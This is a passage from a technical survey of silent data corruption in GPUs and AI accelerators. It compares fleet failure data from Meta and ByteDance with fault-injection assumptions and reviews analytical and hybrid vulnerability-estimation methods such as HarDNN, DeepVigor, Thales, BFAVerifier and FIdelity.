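At these rates, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have an incident every five to nine days, which is similar to Google's estimate. The agreement is only approximate because the companies counted different things. Meta counted only interruptions, so its figure leaves out corruption that nobody noticed. Meta may have missed many errors, since only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN. ByteDance's figure is also a minimum because AEGIS checked only some operations, and other tests found one more faulty GPU.

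These rates have the same unit as FIT, but they do not describe a typical GPU. All 18 incidents were reproducible on the GPUs where they first occurred, which suggests lasting defects. As ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. If the 35 million hours came from about 10,000 GPUs, the size of ByteDance's large training jobs, the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 in a thousand, close to Meta's estimate of one device in a thousand.

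ByteDance's finding of no transient SDCs does not show that radiation is harmless. If each GPU had the 10.7 FIT measured for low-confidence images on the workstation GPU, 35 million GPU-hours would produce only about 0.4 such errors. This is only a rough guide, because data-centre GPUs are larger and run different programs. It suggests that defects cause far more silent corruption than neutrons do in data centres at ground level, though neutrons would matter much more in an aircraft.

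### When defects appear and what triggers them

Defects can appear long after a GPU enters service. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, ByteDance caught 25% during testing before deployment, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Error rates typically rose once a GPU had begun to fail. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

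The researchers conclude that ageing, not faulty manufacturing, is the main cause. The rising error rates support this, but the dates show when someone detected each defect, not when it began. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, so some of those caught after a year may have been faulty for months.

One defective GPU gave wrong 32-bit results for every range of input values the researchers tried, while another failed only within certain ranges. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw only three different wrong answers: a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. The errors disappeared when they rescaled the inputs to fall outside certain ranges.

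This makes the defects hard to find with general tests. The manufacturer's diagnostic programs detected only two of eight faulty GPUs, all of which had passed tests before deployment. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later. Meta's maintenance tests cover its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that becomes faulty soon after a test could corrupt work for weeks unless one of Meta's faster checks catches it.

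Measuring errors can also change how often they occur. When Zheng and colleagues attached detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell. Ma and colleagues found that one machine rarely made errors when they compared its results after every stage of the calculation, but made errors at every training step when they compared its results less often. They think the frequent comparisons left the chips less busy. Detailed field measurements may therefore underestimate how often a defect causes errors in normal use.

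### How field faults differ from injected ones

Injection studies usually assume that a fault is brief, random and unrelated to the data. The table compares these assumptions with the evidence.

| Common assumption | Beam tests | Field records |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flips | One neutron often corrupts several values | Defects often produce several wrong bits or values |
| The fault can strike anywhere | Yes | The same GPU fails again, sometimes in the same unit |
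| The fault affects one run | Yes | The error returns after seconds or days |
| Any input can reveal the fault | Not tested | Some errors need particular operations and values |
| All chips of one type have similar fault rates | Reasonable for radiation | A few defective chips cause most errors |

Single-bit flips remain a reasonable model of particle strikes in memory. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expected only about 2% of upsets in a GPU's registers to affect more than one bit in a word. But a campaign that injects single-bit flips into error-correcting memory mostly tests faults that the hardware would correct.

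One exception is a ByteDance incident in which a stored 32-bit number changed by a single bit between two stages of training, and the error-correcting memory reported no error. Injection studies usually assume this kind of memory fault, but this one occurred on a GPU with a persistent defect.

Faults in arithmetic units produce more complicated error patterns. In another ByteDance case, the errors appeared at regular intervals across the output matrix, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. Lei and colleagues traced them to the matrix circuits of one unit, whose other circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. A random flip in one output value does not reproduce this spacing or repetition.

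Error frequency varies so much between defective machines that no single injection rate can represent them. Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because of SDCs. In one part of the calculation, the share of wrong values ranged from zero to 2.9%, and on some machines the errors came in bursts. During initial training, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) looked almost the same as on a healthy machine, even though the two sets of weights had diverged.

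In further training on question-answering tasks, most models also performed about as well as those from a healthy machine. But on one machine the loss jumped shortly before the end, and its model scored zero on one test. The effects of an SDC may thus depend on when it happens, and a short injection experiment can miss the damaging cases.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-PRISM* that most earlier studies of neural network resilience considered only transient faults. To imitate permanent faults, they simulated stuck bits in the RTL design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted 3×3 patches of the output, always flipping the same bit. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally caused very large errors, and a fault in a cache corrupted an entire row.

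They then reproduced these patterns in software during 7,664 training runs. One setting controlled how often the fault was active, from every training step for a permanent defect to rare steps for an intermittent one. The models withstood infrequent faults, but moderately frequent faults in some circuits and number formats made training fail.

This approach is much closer to the field evidence than single random flips. It still makes an important simplification by activating intermittent faults at random, while the ByteDance defects depended on the operation and its inputs. Tyagi and colleagues also assume that only one defect is active in each run. That seems reasonable for a small cluster, but if one GPU in a thousand is defective, a job with 16,000 GPUs could include about 16 defective ones.

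The choice of fault model also affects which protections look effective. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update, which worked for the intermittent faults it injected. On a GPU that fails in every replay, repeating the step on the same device would produce another error. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* tested a simpler protection on real faulty hardware. Limiting the size of each value in the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) reduced the damage but did not prevent NaNs, which appeared when the researchers trained larger models.

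## Estimating vulnerability by analysis

Analytical methods calculate the effect of a fault from the network's weights and activations, so one calculation can cover many possible faults. Some rank neurons, filters or layers by how much harm a fault there could do, and this ranking is enough for an engineer to decide which third of a network to duplicate. Others estimate a vulnerability factor, which an engineer needs to calculate a failure rate in FIT.

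Suppose a network that classifies images as "car" or "truck" gives one image a car score of 4 and a truck score of 1. One neuron in the last hidden layer has the value 10. Its weight is 0.6 for the car score and 0.1 for the truck score, so it contributes 6 to car and 1 to truck. The other neurons together contribute −2 to car and 0 to truck.

### Rankings from relevance and gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the winning score among the neurons that produced it in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. In the example, the neuron receives a relevance of 6 and the others together receive −2. Researchers add up each neuron's relevance over many images and protect the neurons with the highest totals. In the 2023 literature review, such methods agreed more closely with fault injection than simple estimates did.

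A gradient measures how much the output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. In the example, adding 1 to the neuron's value increases car's lead over truck by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Software libraries calculate the gradients of all neurons in one backward pass through the network, as they do in training, so this takes little more computation than an ordinary run.

Neither relevance nor the gradient is a probability. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, point out that relevance measures how much a neuron contributes to the answer, and that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while a bit flip can cause a very large one. For example, a ReLU neuron whose inputs sum to −0.2 outputs zero, and its gradient with respect to those inputs is also zero, but an error of +5 in the sum would make it output 4.8.

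### The heuristics of HarDNN

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) tested in *HarDNN* how well such scores work without any injection. They ranked feature maps, the planes of neuron outputs that one filter produces as it moves across the image. When an object shifts within the picture, it activates different neurons but mostly the same feature maps, so a ranking of feature maps holds for more images than a ranking of neurons.

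They split the vulnerability of a feature map into two factors. The first is the chance that a fault strikes while the map is being calculated, which they took to be the map's share of all multiply-accumulate operations. This assumes that the large memories have error correction and that all the arithmetic is equally exposed. The second is the chance that an error in one neuron of the map changes the decision. The heuristics replace only this second factor. The table shows how each heuristic scores a feature map and how long it took for ResNet50, compared with 2,048 injections per map.

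| Technique | Score of a feature map | Time for ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | Highest neuron value seen | 2.5 h |
| Range | Highest value minus lowest | 2.5 h |
| Average L2 | Square root of the sum of squared values | 0.02 h |
| Gradient | Average size of the neurons' gradients | 2.5 h |
| Gain | Squared gradient of each rival's gap to the winner, divided by the squared gap | 15.4 h |
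| Modified gain | The same, multiplied by the squared neuron values | 17.0 h |
| Injection | Share of errors that change the decision, or average change in the loss | 35.5 h |

Some of these times depend on the implementation. The first three heuristics all need only ordinary runs, yet their times differ by more than a hundredfold for no obvious reason. The two gain methods were slow partly because the software could process only one image at a time.

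To measure how well each heuristic agreed with injection, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated it on 80% of the correctly classified images and ran reference injections on the other 20%. They sorted the feature maps by the heuristic, added up their measured vulnerability in that order, and compared this curve with the one from injection. The gradient came closest of the six heuristics, with an average distance of 0.067, compared with 0.004 to 0.006 for injection on the 80% set.

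A distance of 0.067 means that protecting maps in the gradient's order covers, on average, about 7 percentage points more or less of the total vulnerability than protecting them in the reference order. A random order would be off by at least about 23 percentage points, because fewer than a third of the maps held 76% of the vulnerability on average.

The time saved by using the gradient is harder to judge because it depends on the number of injections and varies a lot between networks. For ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same ranking as 2,048 when vulnerability was measured by the change in the loss instead of the number of changed decisions. Using 256 would cut the injection time from 35.5 hours to about 4.4, compared with 2.5 hours for the gradient. For GoogleNet, the gradient took five minutes and the full injection campaign more than eight hours.

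A poor choice of fault model may also distort rankings less than probabilities. The team injected single bit flips in 8-bit neurons, random 8-bit values, and random floating-point values within the map's normal range. Single flips did less harm overall, but each map's share of the total stayed nearly the same. The reported differences between single flips and random floating-point values range from 0.000007 to 0.000078. These seem to be average differences between individual shares and, if so, are small partly because a network has thousands of maps. SqueezeNet's 3,944 maps have an average share of 0.00025, and the difference of 0.000078 is 31% of that. All three kinds of error were also confined to one neuron and to a limited range.

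### From a threshold to a probability

*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far a neuron's value has to move before the decision changes, then gets a probability by counting the bit flips that move it that far.

In the example, an error δ in the neuron changes the car score to 4 + 0.6δ and the truck score to 1 + 0.1δ. Truck wins if

1 + 0.1δ > 4 + 0.6δ, which means δ < −6

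So the decision changes if the neuron's value falls by more than 6, but not if it rises. Suppose the chip stores the value as an unsigned 8-bit integer in steps of 0.1. The value 10 is then stored as 100, or 01100100 in binary, and a single-bit fault can flip any one of the eight bits.

| Flipped bit | New stored number | Change in value | Car score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 228 | +12.8 | 11.68 | 2.28 |
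| 64 | 36 | −6.4 | 0.16 | **0.36** |
| 32 | 68 | −3.2 | 2.08 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 116 | +1.6 | 4.96 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 108 | +0.8 | 4.48 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 96 | −0.4 | 3.76 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 102 | +0.2 | 4.12 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 101 | +0.1 | 4.06 | 1.01 |

Only one of the eight flips changes the decision, so the neuron's vulnerability factor for this image is 12.5%. The largest change in the table doesn't alter the decision because it goes in the wrong direction.

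A gradient would miss this. If the neuron held 5 instead of 10 for another image with the same two scores, the gradient would still be 0.5, but the vulnerability factor would be zero because an unsigned number that represents 5 cannot fall by more than 5. The gain heuristic comes from a formula that does bound the probability of a wrong decision. With the average squared error of a random flip, the formula gives an upper limit of 76% for the neuron in the table, which is correct but of little use.

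### How DeepVigor handles a whole network

DeepVigor applies this idea to every neuron in three steps:

1. **Skip harmless neurons.** Add a very large error (10,000, and then −10,000) to the neuron's output, run the network on a batch of images, and calculate the gradient of a function that compares the original winner's score with the other scores. If the gradient is zero for more than 98% of the images, errors in this neuron do not matter. Otherwise the sign of the gradient shows whether the threshold lies below or beyond the test error.
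2. **Find the thresholds.** Search for the smallest increase and the smallest decrease that change the decision.
3. **Map the bit flips.** Calculate how much each possible flip would change the neuron's value, compare the change with the thresholds, and count the harmful flips. This needs no further runs of the network.

The vulnerability factor of a layer is the number of harmful bit flips divided by the product of the number of images, neurons and bits per value. The same count gives a factor for each neuron or bit position. Over a set of images, the method sorts errors into three ranges, in which they never change a decision, always change it, or change it for only some images.

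The second step needs a search because only the last layer has a formula as simple as the one in the example. An error in an earlier layer passes through ReLU functions, pooling and several sets of weights, and each ReLU may switch on or off as the error grows. The method therefore tries a value, runs the rest of the network, and narrows the range until it finds the threshold to within 0.05. This took an average of 9.1 runs per neuron, compared with 32 for flipping every bit of a 32-bit number.

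The search assumes one threshold in each direction, but there may be more. Suppose an error δ raises the truck score from 1 to 1 + δ, while the car score stays at 4 until δ reaches 10 and then rises by 2 per unit. Truck wins when δ is between 3 and 17, and car wins again above 17. A method with a single threshold at 3 would wrongly count errors above 17 as harmful.

Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested DeepVigor on six networks, the largest a 100-class VGG-16, by flipping random bits in neuron outputs. DeepVigor was correct for at least 99.95% of the flips that it classed as harmless or harmful, and for at least 99.91% on images that the analysis had not used.

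The 3.5-fold saving applies to 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit value has only eight possible flips, so testing them all would take fewer runs than the 9.1 the search needed, unless the narrower range of 8-bit numbers also shortened the search. DeepVigor also analysed only activations, and it was too slow for large networks because it had to visit every neuron.

### DeepVigor+

To reduce the work, DeepVigor+ rounds errors to powers of two between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2¹⁰, ignores smaller errors and counts larger ones as harmful. It also calculates which errors can occur. To do this, it flips the same bit in all of a neuron's inputs at once, multiplies each resulting error by its weight, and repeats this for all 32 bits. This gives a distribution of possible errors at the neuron's output, and the search for thresholds only has to try values from that distribution. If 97% of the possible errors lie between the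 two thresholds, the vulnerability factor is 3%.

DeepVigor+ treats a faulty weight as an error in a whole output channel. It apparently adds the same error throughout the channel, whereas the error from a real faulty weight is larger where the activation is larger. It also analyses only a sample, usually 10% of the channels in each layer and a few neurons or weights in each sampled channel.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared the full analysis's results for weights with exhaustive bit flips in 15% of the channels of six networks. The average error in a channel's vulnerability factor was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points, within their target of 1%. The sampled analysis differed from the full analysis by an average of at most 0.065 points per channel.

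This target is lenient because the vulnerability factors of whole networks range only from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2, and weights were less vulnerable than activations. For VGG-16, the average error of 0.94 points per channel is nearly as large as the quantity being estimated. A method that reported zero for every channel might do about as well on this measure. Some of the error could cancel out over many channels, but the upward bias from counting every large error as harmful does not. The team checked the activation results only against its own full analysis, not against fault injection.

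DeepVigor+ was much faster than the data-aware sampling described earlier.

| Network | Data-aware injection | DeepVigor+ (10% of channels) | Ratio | Time on an A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 138,107 runs | 5,634 runs | 24.5 | 8.7 min |
| VGG-16 | 218,664 | 11,759 | 18.6 | 9.6 min |
| MobileNetV2 | 712,264 | 26,441 | 26.9 | 43.5 min |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 356,772 | 23,858 | 14.9 | 19.4 min |
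| ResNet-34 | 653,867 | 43,005 | 15.2 | 46 min |

Analysing ResNet-34 without sampling would take 18.5 days, so most of the speed comes from the sampling.

The ratios also depend on the choice of competitor. If every layer of ResNet-18 had a failure probability of about 1%, the sample-size formula would require only 380 injections per layer for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Covering weights and activations in 20 layers would then take about 15,000 injections, fewer than DeepVigor+ used. A real campaign would need more, because some layers are more vulnerable and nobody knows the probabilities beforehand, but the gap is probably much smaller than 15-fold. The data-aware method is also no longer the strongest competitor, since the newer TreeFI of Bires and colleagues had a lower estimation error on ResNet8.

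Multiplying the whole-network vulnerability factor by a raw fault rate can give the wrong failure rate, depending on how the factor was averaged. DeepVigor+ weights all layers equally in its average, but a random bit flip is more likely to hit a large layer. Suppose one layer has 1,000 values and a vulnerability factor of 10%, and another has 99,000 values and a factor of 1%. The equal-weight average is 5.5%, but the probability that a random flip causes a failure is 1.09%. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the layer results by size.

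The whole-network factor barely changed between eight batches of 100 images. This is consistent with the tenfold effect of input images in the 2026 tests, because random batches have similar mixtures of easy and hard images, while the researchers in the 2026 tests chose images by the network's confidence.

### Which values a hardware fault hits

DeepVigor+ gives the probability that an error in a certain place changes the decision, but not how often a fault in the hardware puts an error there. *Thales* calculates this second quantity for faults in the registers of an accelerator. If all registers have the same raw fault rate, the probability that a fault hits one particular value is

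p = (layer's share of all multiply-accumulates) × (share of registers that hold this type of value) ÷ (number of such values in the layer)

The first term is the share of time that the chip spends on the layer. In the systolic array that *Thales* simulated, 30.56% of the registers hold weights. A convolutional layer with 10,000 weights and 20% of the operations would have p = 0.2 × 0.3056 / 10,000, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ per weight. A fully connected layer with 100,000 weights and 2% of the operations would have 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ per weight, a hundred times less. A software injector that picks weights uniformly would hit the fully connected layer ten times as often as the convolutional one, while hardware faults would hit the convolutional layer ten times as often.

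The formula relies on four assumptions:

- The chip runs one layer at a time.
- Each register holds only one type of value, such as weights or input activations.
- Values of the same type in a layer spend the same time in the registers.
- The registers are in use nearly all the time.

The RTL simulations supported the second and third assumptions. The time a weight spent in a register hardly varied across 200,736 weights, and the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998 with the fault injection results. The largest errors, 6.4%, came from fully connected layers, which used only 74% of the hardware.

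The fourth assumption is the weakest. Two complete image classifiers, CifarNet and ResNet-18, used only 26% and 37% of the hardware. *Thales* therefore gives a corrected formula that treats faults in idle registers as harmless, but the formula's utilisation figures came from RTL simulation. The table gives the networks' accuracy after a fault.

| Network | RTL injection | Estimate, assuming full use | Estimate, with measured use |
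|---|---|---|---|
| CifarNet | 93.1% | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.4% | 82.8% | 87.0% |

With measured use, the errors are 0.70% of the accuracy for CifarNet and 1.58% for ResNet-18, but they are much larger relative to the accuracy lost to faults. The corrected formula implies fault-free accuracies of about 93.6% and 89.5%. If the RTL runs started from the same accuracies, faults reduced accuracy by 0.6 points for CifarNet and 1.0 points for ResNet-18, while the estimates were 1.2 and 2.5 points. *Thales* would then overestimate the loss by more than a factor of two. This comparison is rough because the RTL check used only 20 images.

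*Thales* is only partly analytical, because it still finds the effect of each fault by injection. Testing all 3.5 billion fault sites in MobileNet at one second each would take 111 years, so *Thales* samples sites in proportion to p and chooses the high exponent bits more often. It corrects for this uneven sampling when averaging. This converged far faster than uniform sampling, which had not settled after several thousand samples.

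### A statistical model of many errors

*Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) models the combined effect of many faults rather than each fault individually. A neuron adds up many products, and a sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution. The model therefore assumes that weights, activations and errors are independent of one another and normally distributed around zero. It also leaves out the effect of the activation function.

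The calculation starts with a random bit flip, which changes an 8-bit value ranging from −B to B by about B/√6 (root-mean-square). This is the same 52 steps as in the earlier formula for integer weights. The model then defines r as the typical size of the resulting error divided by the typical spread of the correct values. Under the model's assumptions, r stays about the same from layer to layer, and separate errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

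For a network with two classes, the accuracy on images that it would otherwise get right is

accuracy = ½ + ½ erf(1/r)

where erf is the error function, a standard function for calculating probabilities from a normal distribution. If r is 0.5, the accuracy is 99.8%. It falls to 92% if r is 1 and to 76% if r is 2.

A second formula covers any number of classes, but with two classes and r = 1 it gives 76% instead of 92%. The results differ because the second formula puts the winning score one standard deviation above the others, while the two-class formula puts it two above. In real networks the gap may be different, and it varies between images.

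Huang and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 at 31 bit error rates. Its predictions agreed well with fault injection when they ran one image 10,000 times, but less well on 10,000 different images, because the formula does not account for some images being easier than others. An S-shaped curve fitted to four measured points matched both tests better. Fitting the curve requires fault-injection data, so this more accurate version of the model is not purely analytical.

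The model is more useful for comparing designs. It predicts that a narrower number range makes a network more robust. It also predicts that 8-bit and 16-bit versions are equally affected at the same bit error rate, because a 16-bit value has twice as many flips but each has half the average squared effect. Injection results supported both predictions. The model also correctly identified the three most fragile of VGG-11's eight convolutional layers, using one set of 1,000 images per layer instead of 10,000 images for each of the 56 possible three-layer combinations.

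The assumptions suit scattered flips in integer formats, which the team injected. They fit a single fault less well. In LeNet, the errors from one fault fitted a normal curve in later layers but not in the layer it hit. In floating point, one flip in a high exponent bit can outweigh everything else, so the sum no longer behaves like an average of many small errors. The clustered errors found in beam tests violate the independence assumption.

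### Proving that no flip matters

Formal verification replaces the estimate with a proof. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first tool to prove that bit flips in a network's stored parameters cannot change its answer. Their target is deliberate attacks, but a proof that covers every flip also applies to accidental ones.

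The proof holds for a whole region of inputs, such as an image and all slightly altered versions of it. It covers flips of up to a chosen number of bits in any one weight or bias. BFAVerifier works in two stages:

1. For each parameter, it calculates an interval that contains every value a flip could produce. It then calculates the lowest and highest value that each later neuron could take. If the correct class wins in every case, the parameter is safe.
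2. If some parameters remain undecided, it turns the question into an exact optimisation problem and gives it to a standard solver, which either proves safety or finds a harmful flip.

The first stage can fail for parameters that are safe. A 4-bit weight of −1 can become −2, −3, −5 or 7 after one flip, but the interval covering these values, from −5 to 7, also contains values such as 4 that no single flip produces. BFAVerifier splits the intervals to reduce this problem. It took 14.8 GPU hours on the 8-bit digit classifiers, compared with 488 hours for checking each flip pattern separately.

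The second stage is exact but can be very slow, since the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The team gave each task a limit of one hour. It used networks for handwritten digits and 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The aircraft networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, gave 165 tasks:

| Result | Tasks | Share |
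|---|---|---|
| No flip can change the answer | 14 | 8% |
| A harmful flip exists | 133 | 81% |
| Not decided within an hour | 18 | 11% |

At the same time, BFAVerifier proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the property. Both results can be true because a single bad parameter prevents a proof for the whole network. Such a guarantee is therefore much harder to obtain than a low vulnerability factor, even for tiny networks.

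The partial result is probably more useful to engineers. If every parameter has the same number of bits and 99.5% of the parameters are proven safe, a random bit flip has at most a 0.5% chance of changing the answer for inputs in that region. This upper limit has no sampling error, and engineers can focus protection on the remaining 0.5% of parameters.

The proof does not cover faults in activations, arithmetic or control logic, or faults that hit several parameters. Zhang and colleagues leave floating-point networks for later work, arguing that a flip in an exponent bit can almost always break them, so testing is more practical.

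### When the check shares the method's assumptions

Most of these methods have been compared with injection experiments that use the same kind of fault as the calculation.

| Method | Check | Faults in the check |
|---|---|---|
| HarDNN's heuristics | Software injection | One bit of one neuron output |
| DeepVigor | Software injection | One bit of one neuron output |
| DeepVigor+ | Software injection | One bit of one weight |
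| Statistical model | Software injection | Scattered bits at a set rate |
| *Thales* | RTL simulation | One bit of one register |

The example neuron shows how much such a check can miss. Its vulnerability factor of 12.5% holds for single flips, but other faults in the same neuron give different results:

| Fault in the neuron that holds 100 | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 12.5% (1 of 8) |
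| Two flipped bits | 14.3% (4 of 28) |
| A random 8-bit value | 15.6% (40 of 256) |
| The value becomes zero | 100% |

The last row matters because half of the corrupted values in the gate-level GPU study by Tung and colleagues became zero. If half of the faults in this neuron set it to zero and half flipped one bit, the true factor would be about 56%, but the calculation and the injection campaign would both still give 12.5%.

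The DeepVigor papers defend the single-bit model with the circuit-testing result that a set of tests detecting all single faults also detects most multiple faults. But a vulnerability factor depends on how often faults cause wrong decisions, and this result about detection does not show that single and multiple faults cause them equally often.

DeepVigor's thresholds would still apply under a different fault model, as long as the fault corrupts only one neuron. In the example, the decision changes when the value falls by more than 6, whatever the cause. An engineer could therefore take the patterns of wrong values from a gate-level simulation and repeat only the third step to get a new factor, without running the network again.

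This method stops working when one fault corrupts several neurons, as most neutron-induced errors did in the beam tests on matrix multiplication. Suppose the example network has a second neuron with the same weights, and a fault lowers both values by 4. Each change is below the threshold of 6, so the method would class both as harmless. Together they lower the car score by 4.8, to −0.8, and the truck score by 0.8, to 0.2, so the network's answer changes to truck.

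## Combining analysis with injection

A hybrid method calculates part of a reliability estimate and measures the rest by injection. The calculation usually covers the chip, including which numbers a fault can corrupt and how often. Injection then measures how often the corrupted numbers change the network's decision. This avoids most of the slow hardware simulation. It also works for faults that corrupt several neurons at once, which thresholds for single neurons cannot account for.

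Authors define hybrid methods differently. *ENFOR-SA* uses "hybrid" for an injector that combines two kinds of simulation, with only the faulty part of a program simulated at RTL. *Special Session* (2024), a set of three recipes for assessing accelerators, uses it for analysis combined with injection at several levels. Bolchini and colleagues classed FIdelity as simulation, although it calculates much of its result. A workable rule is to call a method hybrid if its final estimate combines calculated values with results from fault injection. Under this rule, a method that uses injection only to check a finished calculation isn't hybrid, because the injection results don't contribute to the estimate.

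### FIdelity: from flip-flops to output values

He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, estimated the rate at which accelerators fail because of brief bit flips in flip-flops, the one-bit cells that hold values between steps of the logic. Their method does not need the RTL design, because an accelerator's data registers hold the same numbers that the software handles, such as weights and partial sums, and a fixed schedule determines which output values depend on each number. An engineer can therefore use a block diagram to work out which output values a flip affects.

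The team applied this to NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. In their configuration, 16 multiply-accumulate units receive the same input in each cycle but hold different weights, and each unit keeps its weight for 16 cycles. A flipped input bit therefore corrupts 16 output values, one in each of 16 neighbouring channels. A flipped weight bit corrupts between one and 16 values in a single channel, depending on how many cycles remain before the unit loads its next weight. A flipped partial sum corrupts one value. "Reuse factor" is He and colleagues' term for the largest number of values that a flip can corrupt.

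| Flip-flops in NVDLA | Share | Output values that one flip can corrupt | Imitation in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on the way to the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | All that use the input | Flip one input bit |
| Weights on the way to the buffer | 4.8% | All that use the weight | Flip one weight bit |
| Inputs between buffer and multipliers | 16.2% | 16 | Flip one input bit for those 16 values |
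| Weights between buffer and multipliers | 21.6% | Up to 16 | Flip one weight bit for those values |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 | Flip one bit of the value |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 | Replace the value with a random one |
| Global control | 11.3% | Most or all | None: every fault counts as a failure |

Local control includes signals such as the one that marks a multiplier's result as valid. A fault there can let an unpredictable intermediate value through, so the software uses a random one. Global control holds settings for a whole layer, such as its size and number format, and steps through memory addresses. He et al. did not inject global control faults in software because they expected nearly all of them to be fatal. In their experiments, once about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network gave the right answer only about 15% of the time.

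A flip in an idle flip-flop has no effect, so the engineer also estimates how much of the time each group is active. Floating-point circuits are idle when the network uses integers, for example, and multipliers are idle while they wait for data. For one layer, the failure rate in FIT is then

F = R × N × (s₁a₁v₁ + s₂a₂v₂ + … + sₖaₖvₖ)

where R is the raw fault rate per flip-flop, N the number of flip-flops, s a group's share of them, a the fraction of time it is active, and v the probability that a fault in an active flip-flop causes a failure. Injection supplies v for every group except global control, where v is 1. The figure for the whole network is the average over its layers, weighted by their running times.

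Suppose a chip has a million flip-flops, divided as in NVDLA, and the raw rate is 600 FIT per megabyte, the value He and colleagues used. The whole chip's raw rate is then about 72 FIT. The activity and failure percentages below are invented.

| Group | Share | Active | Failures among active faults | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 83.0% | 60% | 3% | 1.08 FIT |
| Local control | 5.7% | 60% | 5% | 0.12 FIT |
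| Global control | 11.3% | 60% | 100% | 4.88 FIT |
| Total | | | | 6.08 FIT |

Global control causes 80% of the failures, but it is the only group into which no faults were injected. If its true share were 15%, with the data share correspondingly smaller, the total would rise by almost 1.6 FIT, more than all the data faults contribute. Injecting more faults into the data would not reveal such an error.

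### How well FIdelity matched RTL

He et al. checked their fault models with 60,000 RTL injections, 10,000 for each of six layers from five networks. The hardware masked most of these faults, but 10,028 caused wrong outputs or a time-out. For the data and local control faults among these 10,028, they injected the corresponding software fault and compared the results.

All 8,262 data faults matched in both the position and the value of every wrong output. The 138 local control faults matched in position but not in value. For the remaining 1,628 cases, which were global control faults, the team ran the rest of the network in software, starting from the faulty RTL results. About 9.5% of these faults did not change the final answer, although the method counts every one as a failure. In the example, correcting for this would lower the total from 6.08 to 5.62 FIT, so the error is small and on the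 safe side.

The comparison covers the effects of faults that disturb the layer, but it provides little evidence about the activity estimates, which determine how many faults have no effect. If the 60,000 faults were spread evenly over the flip-flops, about 6,800 hit global control, but only about 1,600 of those disturbed the layer. The 9.5% presumably refers to active flip-flops. If so, most global control flip-flops were idle or harmless, and assuming that they were always active would give a rate several times too high. Nobody checked the final FIT figure against RTL, because He and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 100 million CPU hours.

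The software models ran more than 10,000 times faster than RTL simulation, so the team could run 46 million injections into three image classifiers, a translation network and the Yolo object detector. With Yolo, NVDLA's flip-flops had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT if a change of more than 10% in precision counts as a failure. ISO 26262 allows 10 FIT for a safety goal, and the team set the limit for the flip-flops at 2% of that, or 0.2 FIT, because the flip-flops cover about 2% of a self-driving chip's area. Protecting all the global control flip-flops would still have left the three image classifiers above this limit.

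Ordinary software injection, with single flips in the network's values, gave rates up to 25 times lower than FIdelity's, which are themselves estimates rather than measurements. This seems to contradict *ENFOR-SA*, where software injection overestimated vulnerability fivefold. The results probably differ because FIdelity includes global control faults, which dominate its total, while *ENFOR-SA* simulates only the grid of processing elements.

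*ENFOR-SA* criticizes FIdelity for replacing the results of some control faults with random values, and for being validated on NVDLA-like accelerators but not on systolic arrays. The random values hardly affect NVDLA's total failure rate, since local control caused only 1.4% of the unmasked faults. They could matter more to an engineer deciding which control signals to protect. He et al. found that changing one output value by more than 100 spoiled the final answer over 45% of the time, compared with less than 4% for smaller changes. About a third of all 16-bit floating-point patterns represent invalid values or numbers larger than 100 in magnitude, so random patterns would often be more harmful than the real errors. In the GPU that Tung et al. simulated, for example, control faults mostly produced zeros.

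The objection about systolic arrays is more serious because a control bit can pass from one element to the next and corrupt a whole column. FIdelity could account for this by giving that bit a larger reuse factor, but only if the engineer knows that the bit moves between elements.

### NVIDIA's two-level model

A GPU runs arbitrary programs, so it has no fixed schedule from which to calculate reuse factors. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) therefore splits the estimate into two parts at the level of machine instructions. Beam tests measure how often neutrons make each type of instruction return a wrong result, and injection measures how often such an error corrupts a particular program's output. The beam tests need repeating only for each new GPU generation, but every program needs its own injections.

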